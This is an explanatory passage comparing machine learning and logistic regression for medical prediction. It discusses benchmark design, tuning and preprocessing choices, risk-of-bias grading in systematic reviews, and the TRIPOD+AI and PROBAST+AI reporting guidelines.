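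Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. On classification datasets with up to 10,000 records and 500 features, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. The paper rescaled AUC on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 on this scale, against 0.752 for CatBoost with default settings, but the rescaling can make even a tiny difference in AUC look large.

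*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent test, with a public leaderboard that its maintainers update. It uses 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 candidates. In the first results, foundation models did best on the smaller datasets and boosting remained strong overall, but combinations of different models did better than any single model. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, then ranked first among single models. Its developers reported that it beat XGBoost with default settings on every classification dataset of up to 10,000 records, and on 87% of the larger ones. That is a far more consistent record than random forest had in 2014, though XGBoost is fairly easy to beat when it is untuned.

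The case for foundation models is weaker for small medical datasets. "Small" in these benchmarks can mean 10,000 records, about 33 times as many as in the Cleveland data. In the much larger heart-attack survey, both foundation models had about the same AUC as the older algorithms. A team with 300 patients has good reason to try TabPFN but probably could not measure a small advantage.

### What the analyst decides

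Benchmarks and medical papers both report results for an "algorithm", but what they test is a particular program with particular settings. The 2014 benchmark included several versions of the common algorithms, and their average ranks differ widely:

| Algorithm | Weka version | Best-ranked version in R or C |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60.5 | 32.9 |
| SVM | 69.8 (SMO) | 36.8 |
| Logistic regression | 78.5 | 65.2 |
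| Decision tree (J48) | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| k-NN | 95.3 | 62.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 107.5 | 101.6 |
| AdaBoost | 122.2 | 57.6 |

(Another table in the same paper gives SMO a rank of 62.8.) AdaBoost is last in the Weka column and third in the other. The Weka version combines trees with a single split each, while the R version combines larger trees. When Fernández-Delgado and colleagues used full J48 trees in Weka's AdaBoost, its rank improved to 72.6. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about boosting and both be right about the program they ran.

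Default settings can matter just as much. *A systematic comparison of supervised classifiers* tested nine Weka programs on artificial datasets with ten classes. With two features and default settings, naive Bayes came first with 74.4% accuracy and the SVM last with 67.4%. With ten features, k-NN came first with 94.3%, and the SVM had 74.0%. Changing only the SVM's penalty for training examples on the wrong side of the boundary raised its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, enough to overtake k-NN. The study picked the best value after seeing the scores, which slightly inflates the gain but can't account for 22 points. Random forest gained about 6 points from its most useful setting, the number of trees, and k-NN gained almost nothing. A ranking at default settings therefore partly measures how well the defaults suit the data.

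Tuning can also make a comparison unfair if one algorithm gets more of it than the others. Wainer tried to limit this by aiming for at most 24 training rounds per algorithm in each search for settings. Few medical papers describe such a limit. Hand expected unequal tuning to give experts and beginners different rankings, and to give specialists in neural networks better results from neural networks than from SVMs.

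Preparing the data raises a similar problem. Hand asks whether linear discriminant analysis is still the same method after someone has transformed skewed features, or replaced missing values instead of dropping patients. If one team does this and another doesn't, both will still publish their results as linear discriminant analysis. The large benchmarks avoid the question by preparing every dataset the same way, but this can still favour some algorithms. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues replaced missing values with zero and turned categories into whole numbers. For k-NN, that makes categories 1 and 2 more alike than 1 and 3, even when the numbering is arbitrary.

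The bias should be strongest when researchers test a classifier they invented. They know how to make it perform well and may run the others at default settings. The statistician Bruce Hoadley joked about a "ping-pong theorem", by which either side in a comparison can win once it has seen the other's score. Inventors don't always win, though. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues included two of their own classifiers, and one finished 23rd and the other near the bottom.

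Even researchers with no favourite method have to decide how to turn a table of results into a ranking. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl and colleagues (2021) took a published benchmark of methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients and varied which datasets and performance measures counted, how failed runs were treated, and how scores were combined across datasets. The methods' ranks changed with these choices, although each choice was defensible on its own. A researcher could therefore produce a biased ranking by trying several options and reporting the one they liked best, without altering any results.

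Changing only the measure used to summarize the results changes the winner of the 2014 benchmark. The random forest tuned over a narrow range of settings has the best average rank, while the same forest tuned over a wider range has the highest average accuracy. The extreme learning machine wins the most datasets and has the highest average accuracy on the datasets that all the leading programs completed.

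## What reviews find when they grade study quality

A benchmark runs every algorithm under the same rules, but researchers comparing medical classifiers choose their own. A tally of published winners counts careful and careless comparisons equally. Some systematic reviewers try to separate them by grading each study's risk of bias, which is how likely its methods are to have distorted the result. They can then check whether the same algorithms win in studies with low and high risk of bias.

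### Logistic regression against machine learning in 71 studies

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues asked whether machine learning predicts patients' outcomes better than logistic regression in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019). They searched Medline for articles from January 2016 to August 2017 and found 927, 71 of which met their criteria. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate features and eight events per feature. They counted trees, random forests, boosting, SVMs and neural networks as machine learning, and counted logistic regression with a penalty on large weights as logistic regression.

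Fifty-eight of the articles gave usable AUCs for both sides, which made 282 comparisons:

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Machine learning's lead in logit AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

Without the grades, they would have found an average lead of 0.25 for machine learning.

The logit is a way of stretching the AUC scale near its upper limit, where improvements are harder to achieve:

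$$\text{logit(AUC)}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, machine learning's AUC would be about 0.06 higher in the comparisons at high risk of bias and no higher in those at low risk. An AUC of 0.75 has a logit of 1.10. Adding 0.34, the difference in the high-risk comparisons, gives 1.44, which converts back to an AUC of 0.81. The same increase in logit would raise an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68, but one of 0.90 only to 0.93.

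The low-risk result doesn't prove that the two are equal. From the same starting point of 0.75, its confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.78, so it is compatible with a real difference of 3 points in either direction. The result is also an average over many algorithms. Single decision trees did worse than the other kinds of machine learning, which all performed similarly.

### How a reviewer judges a comparison

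Christodoulou and colleagues asked five questions about each comparison. The first was whether the researchers had tested the models properly, and the other four were about whether they had treated both sides equally.

| Problem | Comparisons with the problem, or where it was unclear |
|---|---|
| Flawed validation | 119 |
| Measurements such as age cut into categories for one side only | 44 |
| Features preselected using the data for one side only | 39 |
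| Different candidate features for the two sides | 14 |
| Correction for a rare outcome on one side only | 5 |

If a team gives a random forest each patient's exact age but gives logistic regression only whether the patient is over 65, a better result for the forest might come from the extra information.

A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if all five problems were clearly absent. Many validation problems were gaps in reporting. For example, 27 of the 71 studies didn't make clear which patients they had used for tuning. Others were definite errors. Five studies had optimised a model on the test data, and ten had left at least one model unvalidated. When a study had no validated AUC, Christodoulou and colleagues used the AUC from the training patients, which favours algorithms that can memorise the training data.

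They also found that one study gave results only for the machine-learning algorithms that had beaten logistic regression. Another reported an AUC of 0.52 for logistic regression, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87%. A ROC curve through that point must have an area of at least 0.84 × 0.87, or 0.73, so the figures can't all be right.

Most newer reviews use PROBAST, a general tool for grading prediction models. It has 20 questions in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (Gogna, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied it to studies of kidney transplants. A single answer of "no" or "probably no" put a domain, and therefore the whole study, at high risk of bias. By this rule, 208 of 212 studies were at high risk.

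The low-risk group has too few studies to show whether different algorithms win in careful studies. The grades also assess something different from the five questions above. For example, Gogna and colleagues marked a study down if it didn't check calibration. That is a serious gap in a model meant for patients, but it gives neither algorithm an advantage in AUC.

### Did bias cause the wins?

Bias probably caused some of the reported differences between classifiers. Re-analyses have shown that certain kinds of leakage, such as copies of test patients in the training data, help random forests more than logistic regression. But Christodoulou and colleagues compared two groups of published results, and the groups may differ in more than their risk of bias.

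Suppose machine learning really has a 6-point lead for diseases where features matter mainly in combination, and no lead elsewhere. If the teams studying those diseases also happened to report their tuning poorly, the review would show the same pattern even if every team had tuned correctly. Christodoulou and colleagues did not examine how the lead depended on sample size, the number of features or tuning. They recommend testing these influences on the same datasets, as the re-analyses do.

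Comparisons at high risk of bias didn't always favour machine learning. All 23 comparisons with more than 100 features were at high risk, but their median difference in AUC favoured logistic regression by 0.005.

The low-risk comparisons weren't perfectly fair to either logistic regression or machine learning. Only seven of the 71 studies looked for curved relationships when they fitted logistic regression, and 63 didn't mention combinations of features, so more careful modelling might have improved its results. A quarter of the studies that used random forests left them at default settings. I think the review is good evidence that published wins exaggerate machine learning's advantage, but it can't show how much of the 0.34 is due to bias.

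### What newer reviews compare

Newer reviews reach conflicting conclusions, largely because they compare machine learning with different baselines. Some use a logistic regression fitted to the same patients, while others use a published risk score that doctors already had.

Machine learning has little or no lead over a regression fitted to the same patients. Gogna and colleagues found a median lead of 0.01 in AUC across 28 such comparisons, with the middle half of the differences between −0.02 and 0.03. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* pooled 14 studies and found AUCs of 0.76 for machine learning and 0.75 for logistic regression. The difference in logit AUC was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so this result doesn't rule out the lead that Christodoulou and colleagues found in high-risk comparisons.

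Machine learning's lead is much larger against published scores. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 studies, with 89,143 patients, that predicted obstructive coronary disease, the condition recorded in the Cleveland data. The AUC for machine learning was 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.13) than for the comparison models, which were mostly established scores such as Framingham and Diamond-Forrester. In two of the studies, the model classed as machine learning was a logistic regression.

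Guo and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the studies at high risk of bias and described the results as "broadly consistent" with the main analysis. This appears to contradict Christodoulou and colleagues, whose low-risk comparisons showed no lead. But excluding badly conducted studies still leaves a new model with two advantages over an old score. The new model can use more features, and its makers often fit it to patients from the hospital where they test it. The second advantage can't explain the whole lead, which was about as large in studies that tested the model on outside patients (0.10) as in the others (0.08).

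A third group of reviews concerns percutaneous coronary intervention, in which doctors widen a narrowed heart artery from the inside. Yu, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, concluded that machine learning predicted complications after a heart attack better than scores such as GRACE and TIMI. A 2025 review in BMC Cardiovascular Disorders, *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods*, covers 59 studies and found no significant difference for any of five outcomes. It mixes the two kinds of rival, taking either a regression or a risk score from each study:

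| Outcome | AUC, machine learning | AUC, regression or score | P-value | Studies at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, follow-up under a year | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Death, follow-up of a year or more | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 93% |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 89% |
| Kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 86% |

Machine learning is ahead in every row, by 4 to 10 points. The review averaged the two sides separately and then compared the averages, although both came from the same studies. This loses the benefit of comparing models on the same patients, so the test could easily miss a real difference. But the review also took the best machine-learning model from each study, which exaggerates the lead. The table therefore doesn't establish whether machine learning is better.

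The review also compared machine learning's lead when both models had the same features and when they did not. For deaths after a year or more, the lead was 3 points with the same features and 6 points with different ones. For earlier deaths, the lead was similar either way (6 points against 5).

It also cites a test on new patients in which GRACE, an older score, had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.75 for PRAISE, which was built with machine learning.

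### Pooling different patients

Reviews that average each algorithm's scores over different studies can appear to rank the algorithms. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) combines 104 results from reviews and original studies in at least 18 disease categories. Typical scores were 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.80 to 0.82 for SVMs, 0.81 to 0.84 for random forests and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosting. The paper cautions that these figures can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the diseases, features, sample sizes and metrics also differ.

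The transplant review shows how much a model's measured performance can vary with the patients alone. Fourteen groups of researchers tested the same published model, Irish 2010, on their own patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. The lowest figure comes from only 40 patients, so chance probably played a part. But even in the six groups with more than 400 patients, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.78, a wider gap than the one between logistic regression and boosting above.

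Studies can also differ in how rigorously they test their models. In the transplant review, the median AUC was 0.82 for models tested only on the patients used to develop them and 0.72 for models tested on an outside group. If one algorithm appears more often in studies without outside testing, it will look better in a pooled average.

Comparing algorithms within each study avoids most of this, but the average lead may still not apply to a particular hospital. Guo and colleagues report an I² of 95%, so about 95% of the variation in the leads reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. When they grouped the studies by disease definition, the average lead ranged from 0.00 to 0.20 across the groups.

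Reviewers can try to adjust for such differences, but only for those that the studies recorded. *Deep neural networks excel in COVID-19 disease severity prediction* did this for 430 evaluations from 290 studies, and neural networks had the highest AUC. But the country and the share of severely ill patients were also among the strongest influences on performance.

### Several models from one study

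A study that tests five algorithms produces five results from the same patients. If a reviewer counts each result as separate evidence, that study gets five times the weight of a study that tests one algorithm.

*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will not regain independence after doctors reopen a blocked artery. The average AUC was 0.83 for four regression models and 0.81 for 18 machine-learning models. But half of those 18 came from two of the 13 studies, whose models scored fairly low. Regression's lead disappears if each study counts once, with its models averaged, because machine learning then averages 0.835 and regression 0.834.

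The average AUC of 0.83 for the four regression models includes one study's training score of 0.78 for plain logistic regression. That model's AUC in testing was 0.56. With the study's test scores, the average would be 0.79.

Reviewers differ in how they handle studies that test several models. Christodoulou and colleagues kept all the comparisons and used a statistical model that accounts for similarity between results from the same paper. Guo and colleagues kept only the machine-learning model with the highest AUC on each dataset. This avoids double counting but favours machine learning, because choosing the best of several models gives more chances of a lucky result than testing a single traditional score. Gogna and colleagues averaged the machine-learning models instead, which seems fairer if the question is how a typical algorithm performs.

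Reviewers also had to decide what counts as machine learning. Guo and colleagues count all logistic regression, Christodoulou and colleagues exclude its usual versions, and Gogna and colleagues count the penalised version if the original study called it machine learning. A win for the same model could therefore be credited to machine learning in one review and to conventional statistics in another.

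Reviews need checking as much as the studies they cover. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* (Hillier, Scandrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 reviews of how accurately tools predict pressure sores. Only two used proper methods both to combine the results and to assess study quality.

### Large datasets, many features and images

A common reply is that these reviews mostly cover small tabular datasets with few features, and that machine learning's advantages appear only with large datasets, many features or images.

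Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that work on images or signals, so their result doesn't apply to those models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, consider machine learning clearly superior for medical images and text, but not consistently better for tabular data. Logistic regression works well on clinical tables, which tend to be small and noisy, with a few features that doctors chose because they were already known to matter.

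In the coronary meta-analysis, machine learning's lead was larger with clinical features alone (0.13) than with imaging-based features (0.04), which seems to point the other way. This is weak evidence against the claim about images, because a model with imaging-based features may use only a measurement that someone has already taken from a scan, and the competing methods differed between the two groups.

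The evidence is mixed on whether the number of features affects how classifiers compare. In the benchmark of 243 datasets, random forest's lead over logistic regression grew with the number of features. The 23 medical comparisons with more than 100 features showed no lead, but all of them were at high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence.

A large number of patients isn't enough by itself. In the heart-attack survey of 442,067 people, the best of ten models beat plain logistic regression by only 0.0035 in AUC after the researchers removed the leaking features. The amount of data needed also depends on the algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per feature as logistic regression to perform stably.

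Some outcomes also leave little room for better prediction. Whether fertility treatment leads to a live birth, for example, depends on much that a clinic can't record. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.62 to 0.73 for simple regression models. According to the review, a machine-learning AUC of 0.75 is a slight improvement, while one of 0.97 must come from an easier task or from information the model shouldn't have had.

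### What the new guidelines ask for

Two recent guidelines cover both regression and machine learning. One of them, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), by Collins, Moons and colleagues, sets out what researchers should report. Its 27-item checklist includes how they divided the data, why they chose each type of model, and how they built, tuned and validated it. It also includes any correction for a rare outcome and the measures used to assess and compare the models.

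PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, updates the grading tool. It has separate questions for how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it, because a badly built model can still get a fair test. It grades individual models rather than comparisons between them, so reviewers still have to check separately whether the compared models had the same features and the same amount of tuning.

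A well-reported study can still make an unfair comparison. In the stroke review, all 13 studies reported more than 70% of the items on the older TRIPOD checklist, which Chen and colleagues rated as "good", but all 13 were also at high risk of bias in their analysis. If researchers report that they tuned a model on the test patients, readers can discount the result, but the comparison is still unfair.

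There is no clear sign yet that reporting has improved. Of the 71 studies from 2016 and 2017, 21% discussed calibration. In the later reviews, two of 13 stroke studies (15%) did so, as did six of 15 studies (40%) of death a year or more after coronary intervention. The different topics and small numbers of studies could easily explain those differences. Both later reviews stop at studies from 2023, before either guideline appeared, so they can't show whether the guidelines have helped.
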